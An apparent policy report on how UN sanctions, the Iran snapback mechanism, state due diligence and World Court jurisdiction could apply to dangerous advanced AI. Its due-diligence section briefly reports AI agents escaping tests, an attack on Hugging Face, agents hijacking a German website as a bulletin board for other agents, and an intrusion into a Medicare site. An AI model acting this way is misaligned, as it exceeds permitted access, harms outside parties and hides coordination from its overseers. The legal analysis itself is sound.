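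According to the NYU study, permanent members that are developing military AI are likely to resist rules on it, and the members do not now agree enough to create even a dedicated Council body for AI. A narrow resolution on terrorists and criminals has the best chance of passing, because all five would gain from it. It would do something about misuse but much less about loss of control, where the danger may come from a lawful company's own system and nobody intends an attack. The 2004 model's duty to keep hazardous materials secure at home could help with loss of control, if the Council were willing to apply it to the leading developers.

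### North Korea

North Korea was an easier case for the Council than a leading AI power would be, because it was poor and isolated and none of the permanent members wanted it to have nuclear weapons. After its first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and created a committee to run them. The Council added an expert panel in 2009, after a second test, and tightened the sanctions repeatedly, with six further resolutions in 2016 and 2017 alone. Russia supported the sanctions, which *Russia's Veto* (2024), from the American research institute CSIS, calls the most robust sanctions regime in history.

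The sanctions made the weapons programme more expensive but did not stop it. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests after 2006 and built long-range missiles. By the last test, in 2017, the Council had already banned much of the country's trade, so each further step required more of China, North Korea's main trading partner.

Agreement among the five permanent members ended on 26 May 2022, when China and Russia vetoed a United States proposal to strengthen sanctions on North Korea after a series of ballistic missile launches. The other thirteen Council members voted in favour. The existing sanctions stayed in force. DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022) describes this as the Council's first split over North Korea since it began punishing the country in 2006. The General Assembly scheduled a debate for 8 June under the rule it had adopted a month earlier,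 according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022).

Russia then withdrew its support for the expert panel, whose mandate the Council had to renew every year. In March 2024 the Council postponed the vote by six days to allow more negotiation, and on 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining. The panel closed at the end of April.

UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, the UN's summary of the meeting, reports that Russia said the panel published biased information and the sanctions had lost touch with reality. Russia also objected that the sanctions were open-ended, and proposed that they all expire after a year unless the Council renewed them. This would have let Russia end the sanctions by vetoing their renewal. The sponsors refused, but agreed to keep the panel's midterm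 report confidential and to link the renewal of the panel's mandate to wider talks on sanctions.

The American representative gave a different reason for the veto: in its last year, the panel had begun to report on violations by Russia itself. South Korea and several other members accused Russia of buying North Korean munitions for the war in Ukraine. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Russia dismissed the accusations as unfounded insinuations.

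Whatever Russia's motive, the timing is bad news for AI monitoring. The Council renewed the panel unanimously for 14 years, but the unanimity ended soon after the experts began writing about a permanent member. Investigators tracing smuggled chips or stolen model weights would come across American and Chinese companies much sooner, perhaps in their first report.

The Swiss representative noted that the sanctions committee kept its mandate, and the sanctions still bind every UN member. But the committee lost its regular source of independent evidence. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other governments set up their own monitoring team outside the UN, where no veto can close it. The team can publish intelligence that its members are willing to share, but it represents eleven like-minded governments, so Russia and China can dismiss its findings more easily than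 those of a panel they helped to create.

### Iran and a rule that turned the veto around

Iran's case began in much the same way. From 2006 the Council passed resolutions requiring Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and cooperate with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate. It also imposed sanctions that froze assets and restricted trade in arms and missile technology. Resolution 1737 set up the sanctions committee in 2006, and Resolution 1929 added a panel of experts in 2010.

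In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. UN Press reported at the time that the resolution's provisions would expire after ten years if all went well.

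The Western governments worried that if Iran took the relief and then broke the deal, Russia or China could veto a new resolution to restore the sanctions. The negotiators solved this with a mechanism diplomats called the snapback, which changed what the Council would vote on. If any participant in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance" by another, the old sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief.

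| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback under Resolution 2231 |
|---|---|---|
| What the draft resolution would do | Impose sanctions | Continue the relief from sanctions |
| What it needs to pass | Nine votes and no veto | Nine votes and no veto |
| What happens if it fails | No sanctions | The old sanctions return |
| What a veto achieves | Blocks sanctions | Restores sanctions |

The Charter's voting rules did not change. A permanent member could bring back the sanctions on Iran by vetoing the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief, but no permanent member could use its veto to stop them from returning.

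The deal was in trouble long before anyone used the snapback successfully. The United States left it in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and in 2019 Iran began breaching the deal's limits. The United States tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, but the attempt failed because most Council members held that a country that had left the deal could no longer act as a participant.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the nuclear deal with Iran, triggered the snapback of UN sanctions in late August 2025, less than two months before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. They offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, dealt with concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran, which Israel and the United States had bombed in June, did not meet these terms in time.

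On 19 September, South Korea, as the Council's president, put forward the required draft to continue sanctions relief for Iran. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, until 18 April 2026, to leave time for talks. That proposal also failed, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

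AP (2025) described the procedure as designed to be veto-proof, but the vote did not fully test this. Both drafts were five votes short, so they would have failed even if no permanent member had a veto. The deciding factor was that Iran's supporters, rather than its opponents, had to find nine votes.

### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognise

Russia and China rejected the result at once. RFE/RL (2025), an American-funded broadcaster, reported that Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Russia argued that the three European states had broken the deal themselves and, according to UN News (2025), that they had skipped its dispute procedure. China blamed the American withdrawal for the crisis. Britain replied that Resolution 2231 required only a notification from a participant that believed there was significant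 non-performance, and that the Council had received one.

The European position looks stronger on the wording alone. If sanctions returned only when everyone agreed that the complaint was justified, Russia and China would have had their veto back. Their better argument is about good faith, that a state that has broken a bargain should not be able to punish the other side for breaking it too. The resolution gave the Council no quick way to settle such an argument, and no court has ruled on it.

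The UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, treated the sanctions as restored and put the committee's website and sanctions list back online. Russia, China and Iran maintain that all of this ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 reached its expiry date. UN Press' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, a summary of a June 2026 meeting, reports that the permanent members were still split three to two on whether any sanctions are in force.

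The two sides have fought over this through procedure. Russia and China objected to holding meetings on Iran in March, June, September and October 2026, and lost the procedural vote each time by 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions. They have had more success inside the committee, which has been unable to do any work because the Council could not agree on who should chair it. In April the Secretariat proposed eight experts for the revived panel, and Russia and China rejected them all, diplomats told The National. The two countries later vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which expired nine days after the veto, on 26 September, before any expert had taken up the job.

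A year earlier Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst at a Washington institute who supports pressure on Iran, had told RFE/RL that he would judge the snapback by whether its backers could recreate an expert panel. The snapback has failed that test, but the restored sanctions still give governments that accept them, including those of the Western financial centres, a legal basis for freezing Iranian assets and refusing arms deals. Russia and China, the states most likely to sell Iran weapons, do not accept the sanctions.

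The snapback has not brought the inspectors back either. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Council on 27 October 2026 that the agency had withdrawn them all by the end of June 2025 because of the military attacks, and that they had been available to return for many months. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that Iran has let them work only at the Bushehr power plant, so the agency cannot verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A new war with Israel and the United States had begun in the meantime. The Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026) reports a letter of 2 December in which Iran denied that the secretary-general or the IAEA still had any authority to report under resolution 2231.

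The drafting is not to blame for all of this. The snapback was meant to restore sanctions despite Russian and Chinese opposition, and legally it very probably did, but it could not make the two countries help enforce them.

### Using the same device for AI

An AI resolution could copy the central idea. The Council might ban the sale of advanced chips to a state with a dangerous training programme, then suspend the ban once the state accepted inspectors. If another party reported a serious breach, the ban would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep it suspended. The state's allies would have to win that vote to protect it, because they could not use a veto to stop the ban from returning.

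Resolution 2231 restored the sanctions on Iran automatically but left the committee's chair and the choice of experts to negotiation, and the panel needed a fresh vote within a year. An AI resolution could instead set up a standing inspection office, with a director already appointed and a mandate of ten years, about as long as the current one for the Resolution 1540 committee. It could also make sanctions relief depend on the inspectors' mandate, so that the chip ban returned if the mandate lapsed. A permanent member that vetoed the renewal would then bring back the sanctions it wanted to avoid. Russia's 2024 proposal for North Korea also tied monitoring to sanctions, but there the sanctions would have expired unless the Council renewed them.

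Drafters would also have to specify who may send the notification, whether a state in breach of its own promises still qualifies, and who settles a dispute about that within 30 days. An expiry date can also cause problems. The October 2025 expiry led the European states to act in the last weeks before it, and afterwards gave Russia and China their simplest argument.

This still requires the permanent members' consent, only at an earlier date. Any of the five could have vetoed Resolution 2231 in July 2015, but Russia and China had particular reasons not to. The resolution lifted sanctions on Iran, with which both traded. The snapback could restore only measures that both had already voted for, it would expire after ten years, and it was aimed at neither of them.

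The United States and China would find it harder to accept a snapback that applied to them. The American government would have to vote for a rule that let China, by sending a letter, start a 30-day countdown to sanctions on the American AI industry that the United States could not veto. China would have to accept the same risk from the United States. Both might agree to a snapback for other countries that host dangerous AI projects, since each would gain some control over a shared threat and give up little. They would need to agree before a crisis, while neither yet had an ally to protect.

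## Duties that existing law places on states that host AI developers

Customary international law already requires states that host AI developers to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries. This duty does not depend on Security Council action or an AI treaty. But judges developed the rule in cases about fumes, mines and river water, and lawyers disagree about how much of it applies to software.

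### Fumes, mines and a pulp mill

UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the duty of due diligence to a 1928 arbitration over an island. In the best-known early case, *Trail Smelter*, sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States went to arbitration, and in 1941 the arbitrators declared that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury in another state. They held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and imposed controls on its emissions. The award has limited weight as a precedent because Canada had agreed in advance to pay for proven damage. The arbitrators also required clear and convincing evidence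 of injury, which is easier to provide for damage to crops and forests than for a computer intrusion.

In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The World Court never established who laid the mines, but its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment held that Albania must have known about them, because it kept a close watch on the strait, and should have warned approaching ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. The victim therefore need not prove who acted, only that the host state knew and could reasonably have done something. But the Court would not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters. By the same reasoning, Brazil could not prove that the American government knew of a dangerous AI system just by tracing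 an attack to a data centre in Texas.

The Court explained what care involves in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over mills on their shared river. A state needs adequate rules and must enforce them with some vigilance, against private operators as well as public ones. It must also ensure that an environmental assessment is done before any project that may cause significant harm across a border. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties by authorising the mills without properly informing Argentina and their joint river commission, but it rejected Argentina's substantive claims because Argentina could not prove that the working mill had harmed the river. A country that complained about a foreign AI laboratory might well get the same mixed result, since it is easier to show that a government failed to give notice than that it caused the damage.

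The no-harm rule, the duty of prevention and due diligence overlap. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026) suggests treating the no-harm rule as the basic obligation, the duty of prevention as its detailed version for the environment, and due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state has done enough. Oyarzábal sits on the International Law Commission, a body of 34 experts whom the General Assembly elects to draft and clarify international law. Penelope Ridings's *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (2026) describes how scholars have moved from treating due diligence as a duty in its own right to treating it as a standard attached to some other duty. If these scholars are right, a government complaining about an AI laboratory must first identify the duty to which the standard attaches.

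### What reasonable care requires

In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the World Court repeated that due diligence requires states to use all means reasonably available to them to prevent harm, but does not require them to succeed. The measures required vary with each state's capabilities. They include risk assessments, notifying and consulting other states where appropriate, and precautions that take account of scientific information and international standards.

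A state has a duty to prevent harm only if it could have foreseen it. A government would now find it much harder to dismiss as speculation the risk that an AI system will break out of a test and attack outsiders. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) lists several incidents besides the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, including one in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. Ryan Calo, an American law professor quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, says that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". He was discussing lawsuits against companies under American law, but a government that has read the same reports would struggle to claim ignorance before an international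 court.

It is less clear how much a government ought to find out for itself. Oyarzábal wants the Commission to examine the "ought to have known" standard more closely, and argues that better technology raises how much a state can be expected to know. A government that knows only in general that AI agents sometimes escape their tests might be required to pass a safety law, but if it knew of a particular escape, it would have to step in at once.

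The state must also have power over the source of the risk. The American and Chinese governments can inspect, fine or close the leading laboratories in their countries, so they would find it hard to claim that they were unable to act. A small state with one foreign-owned data centre could make that claim more credibly, though it could still ask for help or pass on a warning.

Most of the argument would be about what counts as a reasonable measure. For an AI laboratory, such measures might include independent tests before release, secure containment during evaluations, protection of model weights and prompt reports of incidents. They might also include telling the affected country, since, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Australia criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report an intrusion into a Medicare statistics site. No court has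 listed such measures. A government accused of doing too little could answer that hardly any other state does more, which would be a fairly good defence while practice remains weak everywhere.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's own

A government could argue more directly that the AI company's conduct was the host state's own. The International Law Commission set out the tests for when private conduct counts as a state's in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Courts treat the main rules as customary international law, although the articles are not a treaty.

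| Who runs the AI system | Does the conduct count as the state's own? |
|---|---|
| An army or ministry laboratory | Yes, even if officials exceed their orders (Articles 4 and 7) |
| A company to which the law gives public powers, such as border control | Yes, when it uses those powers (Article 5) |
| A company acting on the government's instructions, or under its direction or control | Yes, for that conduct (Article 8) |
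| A company whose conduct the government later adopts as its own | Yes, as far as the government adopts it (Article 11) |
| A commercial developer acting for itself | No, but the state may answer for its own failure to prevent the harm |

Control is hard to prove. In 1986 the World Court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. A research grant, a defence contract or a government shareholding would not be enough to make everything an AI company does an act of the state.

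Attribution is much simpler when the army runs the system, but the state may not have intended what the system did. Van Benthem asks what would follow if a state's defensive AI interfered with another state's sovereignty without its operators' knowledge. The 2001 articles contain no general requirement of intent, so whether the state is responsible depends on the rule it allegedly broke. Lawyers still dispute whether respect for sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace.

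A claimant will usually have a stronger case if it challenges the host government's inaction. Parliaments and regulators are organs of the state, so their failure to pass or enforce a safety law is the state's own conduct, and the claimant does not have to prove that the government controlled the company. The Court reasoned this way in the climate opinion, where it said that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions.

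The Tehran hostages case shows how one event can support both a claim that a state failed to prevent harm and a claim that the state itself committed it. When militants seized the American embassy in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it, since it knew of the danger and had the means to act. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation, it became an act of the Iranian state. A president who defended an AI intrusion abroad and kept the stolen data for the government's use would risk making the intrusion an act of the state.

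### Whether the duty covers cyber harm

The no-harm rule is most firmly established for physical damage. The Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, which are separate from its articles on responsibility, cover only activities that threaten harm through their "physical consequences". There is a good chance that they would cover an AI system that opened the gates of a foreign dam, but they probably would not cover one that copied a tax database.

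Governments have agreed on a weaker, voluntary norm for computer attacks. In 2015, a UN group of government experts stated that states should not knowingly allow internationally wrongful acts using information technology from their territory. Another such group explained in 2021 that a state counts as knowing when it is aware of the activity or has been notified in good faith. UNIDIR notes that the 2021 report does not require states to monitor everything that happens on their networks.

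The term "internationally wrongful act" fits AI accidents badly because it normally means an act by a state, not by a company that loses control of a model. The Corfu Channel judgment's broader language, about acts contrary to other states' rights, would suit these cases better.

Some lawyers conclude that state practice is still too limited to establish a binding customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace. Others reply that a general duty applies to new technology unless states exclude it. The second view is more convincing for severe physical harm, because it would be odd if a state had to stop fumes from damaging a foreign town but could ignore software that cut off the town's water. It is less convincing for stolen data, because governments have long spied on one another without accepting that a general rule forbids it.

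An authoritative answer may take years. In 2025 the Commission added due diligence to its programme and appointed Ridings to lead the work. Her first report, dated March 2026, surveys the field and leaves open the legal character of due diligence. Oyarzábal warns against simply copying environmental law into other areas. He recalls that a study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, gave up on the subject because it could not find a method that worked across fields.

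### Proving the cause and paying for the damage

International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026), which mainly concerns the use of force, distinguishes factual from legal causation. Conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it, and a legal cause if the link between them is direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding the state responsible.

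Suppose an American company publishes a model's weights, a criminal group in a second country removes the safeguards, and the group's agents shut down Brazil's payment system from servers in a third. The United States could argue that the criminals' decision broke the causal chain between the release and the harm. It could also argue that the criminals would otherwise have used an equally capable Chinese model, so the release was not a factual cause. Brazil would reply that the American government should have foreseen criminal misuse.

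A claimant may be able to establish a breach without proving that the state could have prevented the harm. In 2007 the World Court held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, although Bosnia had not proved that Serbia could have stopped it. But the Court awarded no compensation, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbian action would have averted the killings. A victim of an AI accident could likewise obtain a declaration that the host state should have regulated the laboratory, but receive no compensation.

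If the government did take reasonable care and the harm happened anyway, it has broken no rule and owes nothing on this basis. According to a United Nations account of its work, the Commission took up this gap in 1978, as a separate subject from wrongful acts. Its 2006 principles recommend prompt compensation for victims, mainly from whoever ran the hazardous activity, but they do not bind states. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that research on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected who should pay afterwards, especially when the damage crosses borders.

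### A duty to guard against extinction

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing law already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely that is. They base this duty partly on the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting when harm may be irreversible. They also rely on the right to life, which requires governments to protect people from threats, including those from private companies, as well as to refrain from killing them. On their strictest reading, developers would have to understand a system's possible dangers before a government let them sell it.

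Druzin and colleagues also discuss the objection that precaution would sacrifice sure benefits to speculative fears. Their best reply is that Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. This shows that strict AI rules would be sensible, but not that states have already agreed to an obligation to adopt them. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a weaker reading of the principle that permits precautionary rules without requiring any.

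The climate opinion, issued a few months after their article, only partly supports their argument. The Court included precautionary measures in due diligence, "if necessary". It also called the standard of care for the climate "stringent", but it did so after finding that the risk was "indisputably established". Scientists have no comparable agreement that AI poses a risk of extinction, and the incidents of 2026 are evidence about loss of control on a far smaller scale.

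Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because courts and monitoring bodies that can hear complaints already exist. But neither China nor the United States has accepted the jurisdiction of a human rights court or let individuals complain to the UN's Human Rights Committee. The argument is therefore more useful against European governments, which are subject to the European Court of Human Rights but host few of the leading developers.

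### How the General Assembly asks for an opinion

The World Court could settle some of these questions in an advisory opinion. Advisory proceedings have no defendant, so they don't require any state's consent. Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly ask the Court for an opinion on any legal question. The Assembly did this in December 2024, when it asked about Israel's obligations towards the UN and other organisations in the Palestinian territory (International Court of Justice, *The General Assembly of the United Nations requests an advisory opinion*, 2024).

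No state can veto the General Assembly's request for an advisory opinion from the World Court, and in practice the Assembly has needed only a simple majority of the members voting for or against. Its 1994 request on nuclear weapons passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, short of two-thirds. The Court then invites written statements from states and international organisations, and usually holds hearings. It may decline to answer, but it has never refused the Assembly. In 1996 it refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons because their legality lay outside the agency's field. A technical UN agency that asked about AI and international security could face the same objection.

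The Court took 19 months to give its nuclear opinion and almost 28 to give its climate opinion, although it answered the 2024 request about Israel in ten. Developers could release and replace several generations of AI models before the Court answered a question about AI, so the question would have to concern duties that do not depend on a particular model.

### The nuclear weapons opinion

In July 1996 the Court answered the Assembly's question about whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. It found no rule that specifically authorised these weapons and, by 11 votes to 3, no comprehensive and universal ban on them. The judges split seven to seven on the central paragraph, and the president's casting vote decided it. That paragraph declares that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that the Court could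 not say whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Three of the seven dissenters voted against the paragraph because they thought the weapons were illegal without exception.

This left undecided the case on which the nuclear powers base much of their deterrence policy. The judges did agree unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and bring the talks to a conclusion. The United States and Russia later retired thousands of Cold War warheads, but mostly through their own agreements and decisions, and no nuclear power disarmed because of the opinion. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so later. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning the weapons.

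The World Court stated in 1996 that countries must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. In 2025 it relied on that statement to extend the duty of prevention, which had covered harm between neighbours, to harm to the global climate. Lawyers could cite the 1996 statement again if an AI system caused damage in many countries at once.

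### The climate opinion

The request for an advisory opinion on climate change began with a youth campaign in the Pacific. Vanuatu took it up, and 132 states co-sponsored the General Assembly's resolution of March 2023, according to *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability* (Le Moli, 2026). The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) counts this as the Court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion in nearly 80 years.

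The Court held that states have climate duties under custom and human rights law as well as under the climate treaties, so a state that leaves the Paris Agreement still has climate duties. States must cooperate and must regulate private actors, as Mondaq's *ICJ Climate Advisory Opinion* explains. A state that breaches its duties may have to stop the wrongful conduct, promise not to repeat it and repair the damage. The Court accepted that a causal link is harder to prove for climate change than for local pollution, but said it is not impossible and must be assessed case by case.

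E-International Relations' *Climate Justice after the ICJ* (2025) treated the opinion as a constitutional moment and expected it to help litigants sue large polluters. In May 2026, the General Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States had tried to have the draft withdrawn, according to Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* lists Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States among the opponents.

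The resolution calls on all states to comply with their obligations. It also provides for a UN report in 2027, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Climate Rights International, a campaign group, complains in *UN* (2026) that this follow-up rules out any assessment of whether particular states have complied. The majority that endorsed the law was evidently unwilling or unable to have the UN check which states were breaking it.

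### A question about AI

No government appears to have proposed an advisory opinion on advanced AI so far. If one did, it could copy the two-part structure of the climate request and ask:

> (a) What are the obligations of states under international law to prevent general-purpose AI systems that private or public bodies develop, operate or release within their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states?
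>
> (b) What are the legal consequences for states that, by their acts or omissions, breach these obligations and cause such harm?

This wording, like the climate request, is about what states must do. A question like the nuclear one, on whether states may build superhuman AI, would invite a leading AI power to argue that its survival depends on not falling behind, and the judges might again leave the hardest case undecided. The phrase "significant harm" does not mention physical damage, so the Court would have to decide whether cyber harm counts. Drafters could also borrow from the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), which affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, but a question that clearly included weapons would probably lose votes.

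The General Assembly might have enough votes to ask the World Court to define states' liabilities even without the leading AI states, since its December 2025 resolution on military AI passed easily despite American and Russian opposition. But that resolution supported informal talks, which is much easier for governments than asking a court to define their own liabilities, and those hoping to attract AI investment might abstain.

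In its answer, the Court could settle whether the no-harm rule covers damage done through software and whether a government is responsible for risks it should have discovered. The Court might also say that states must require risk assessments for the most capable systems and warn other countries after one escapes. It could decide whether these duties extend to the release of model weights. National courts, treaty negotiators and any state that later had a way to sue could use such findings.

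The Court could not order anyone to halt a training run or admit inspectors. It would be unlikely to set a computing threshold, which is a choice for negotiators. It would also be unlikely to rule that a particular government had broken the law when the question did not ask about one. China and the United States could reject the opinion without penalty.

Asking the Court about this duty also carries a risk. The United States cannot currently cite a ruling that its duty of care excludes cyber harm, and other governments can argue that the duty covers it. If a divided Court found too little state practice to support such a duty, every state with an AI industry could cite that finding to oppose regulation.

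## Taking an AI dispute to the World Court

A government that wants more than an advisory opinion can sue another state in the World Court, and the judgment will bind both. But it must first show that the other state has consented to the Court's jurisdiction, its legal power to hear the case. China and the United States have given no general consent, which would stop most claims over advanced AI before the judges reached the facts. The veto matters only if the loser ignores the judgment and the winner asks the Security Council to enforce it.

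The same few states benefit from both obstacles, which makes the two easy to confuse. But no permanent member can veto the filing of a case, a ruling against itself, or the election of a judge. Africanews' *Kenya’s Phoebe Okowa elected to International Court of Justice* (2026) reports that Okowa, a Kenyan lawyer, won 183 votes in the General Assembly and 13 in the Council that November. Nine candidates competed for five seats, and she needed three rounds of voting, according to WAM's *UN elects five judges to International Court of Justice* (2026). Permanent members usually have a judge on the Court, but only by custom. Britain lost its seat in 2017 and won one back in the 2026 election, and Russia lost its seat in 2023.

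Judges tend to favour their own countries. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo analysed the Court's voting record in 2005 and found that judges sided with their home state about 90% of the time. A state with no judge of its own on the Court may appoint one for its case. Each side can therefore have one likely supporter among fifteen or more judges, which gives it far less power than a veto would.

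### How a state gives its consent

Only states can be parties to a case at the World Court. If an AI agent damaged a private hospital, the hospital would have to persuade its government to take up the claim, usually after the hospital had tried the courts of the country responsible. The defendant would be another state, which must have consented to the court's jurisdiction. ELAC (2023), an Oxford institute that studies law and armed conflict, calls this need for consent a major difference from domestic courts, which can compel anyone within the state's jurisdiction to appear.

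Two governments that both want a ruling can sign a special agreement to submit their dispute to the Court. The Swiss foreign ministry publishes model clauses for this in a handbook. The United States and Canada used a special agreement to have the Court draw their maritime boundary in the Gulf of Maine, which it did in 1984. An AI dispute might reach the Court this way if both governments cared more about settling it than about winning, for example if they disagreed over who should pay for an accident.

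A state can also sue first and ask the defendant to consent afterwards. Until the defendant agrees, the International Court of Justice doesn't put the case on its list or take any steps in it. France consented in April 2003, four months after the Republic of the Congo filed a case against it, and the Court described this as the first time the procedure had worked under its current rules.

Many treaties contain a clause that sends disputes about the treaty to the Court. A state that joins such a treaty consents in advance, but only to cases about that treaty, and it can often opt out of the clause. The United States and China have both done so for the Genocide Convention. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, to which the United States belongs, a dispute can go to the Court only if both sides agree. The UN's newer cybercrime convention, adopted in 2024, has a stronger clause but lets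 a state opt out when it joins.

A state harmed by an AI incident might therefore look for a treaty written for some other purpose. One possibility is the 1971 Montreal Convention on aviation safety, which has a clause giving the Court jurisdiction over disputes. The United States has accepted that clause, but China has opted out. If an AI agent run from the United States disabled a foreign airport's navigation system, the affected state could allege that the American government had not taken practicable measures to prevent the attack. But the convention deals with intentional offences by people, so the claim would be hard to make if nobody had intended the agent to do it.

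States can also withdraw consent they gave by treaty. The United States has done so several times after cases went against it. In 2005 it left the protocol that had let Germany and Mexico sue over foreigners on death row. In 2018 it ended a friendship treaty with Iran on the day the Court relied on that treaty to order a partial lifting of sanctions. A clause giving the Court jurisdiction over AI treaty disputes would need a long notice period for withdrawal and a rule that the Court keeps any case already filed.

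### Accepting the Court in advance

The broadest form of consent is a declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, known as the optional clause. A state that makes one agrees that any other state that has done so can sue it on any question of international law, including whether the host of an AI laboratory failed in its duty of due diligence. According to *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026), Iceland's declaration of February 2026 brought the number of acceptances to 75, fewer than two in five UN members.

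The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council that still accepts the World Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* marks France and the United States as states whose acceptances have ended, and does not list China or Russia.

| Permanent member | General acceptance | History |
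|---|---|---|
| China | None | The Nationalist government accepted in 1946. The People's Republic disowned that acceptance in 1972, soon after taking over China's UN seat. |
| France | None since 1974 | It withdrew after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. |
| Russia | None | Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever accepted. |
| United Kingdom | In force | It excludes several kinds of dispute, including those with Commonwealth countries. |
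| United States | None since 1986 | It withdrew during the case that Nicaragua had brought against it. |

France and the United States both withdrew from the optional clause because another state had used it against them. Withdrawing also limits what they can do, because acceptance is reciprocal. The United States cannot use the clause to sue Japan, and neither of the two leading AI states could use it against the other, however dangerous the other's laboratories became. Even if the United States accepted the clause again, Brazil could not use it to sue, because Brazil's own acceptance expired decades ago.

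States that have accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction can still exclude particular subjects through reservations. Poland, Romania and Slovakia exclude disputes about protecting the environment. Pakistan excludes "all matters related to the national security" of the country. A government could add a similar reservation to keep AI disputes out of court.

Some governments could exclude AI disputes from the Court's jurisdiction after learning that a claim was coming. Canada and the United Kingdom both require six months' written notice before anyone sues them, and both reserve the right to amend their reservations with immediate effect. If a country gave notice of a claim over a British AI laboratory, the British government would have six months to exclude AI. In *Compulsory in Name Only*, Penny (2026) calls Canada's adoption of the notice rule in 2023 an "effective withdrawal" from the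 optional clause. That may be too strong, because a government that changed its terms to escape a particular case would do some harm to its reputation, but a claimant could not rely on that to deter it.

### Nicaragua v. United States

The best-known attempt to hold a permanent member to account began on 9 April 1984, when Nicaragua sued the United States. The American government was backing the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. The Central Intelligence Agency had also organised the mining of Nicaraguan harbours and attacks on ports and oil installations. Nicaragua claimed that these actions broke the bans on using force and on intervening in another state's affairs, and also broke a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. It asked the Court to order the United States to stop and pay compensation.

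The American government expected the case and, three days before Nicaragua filed it, told the UN that its 1946 acceptance of the optional clause would immediately stop covering disputes with Central American states. It also argued that Nicaragua's acceptance, made in 1929 under the Court's predecessor, had never taken effect because Nicaragua had not completed the paperwork.

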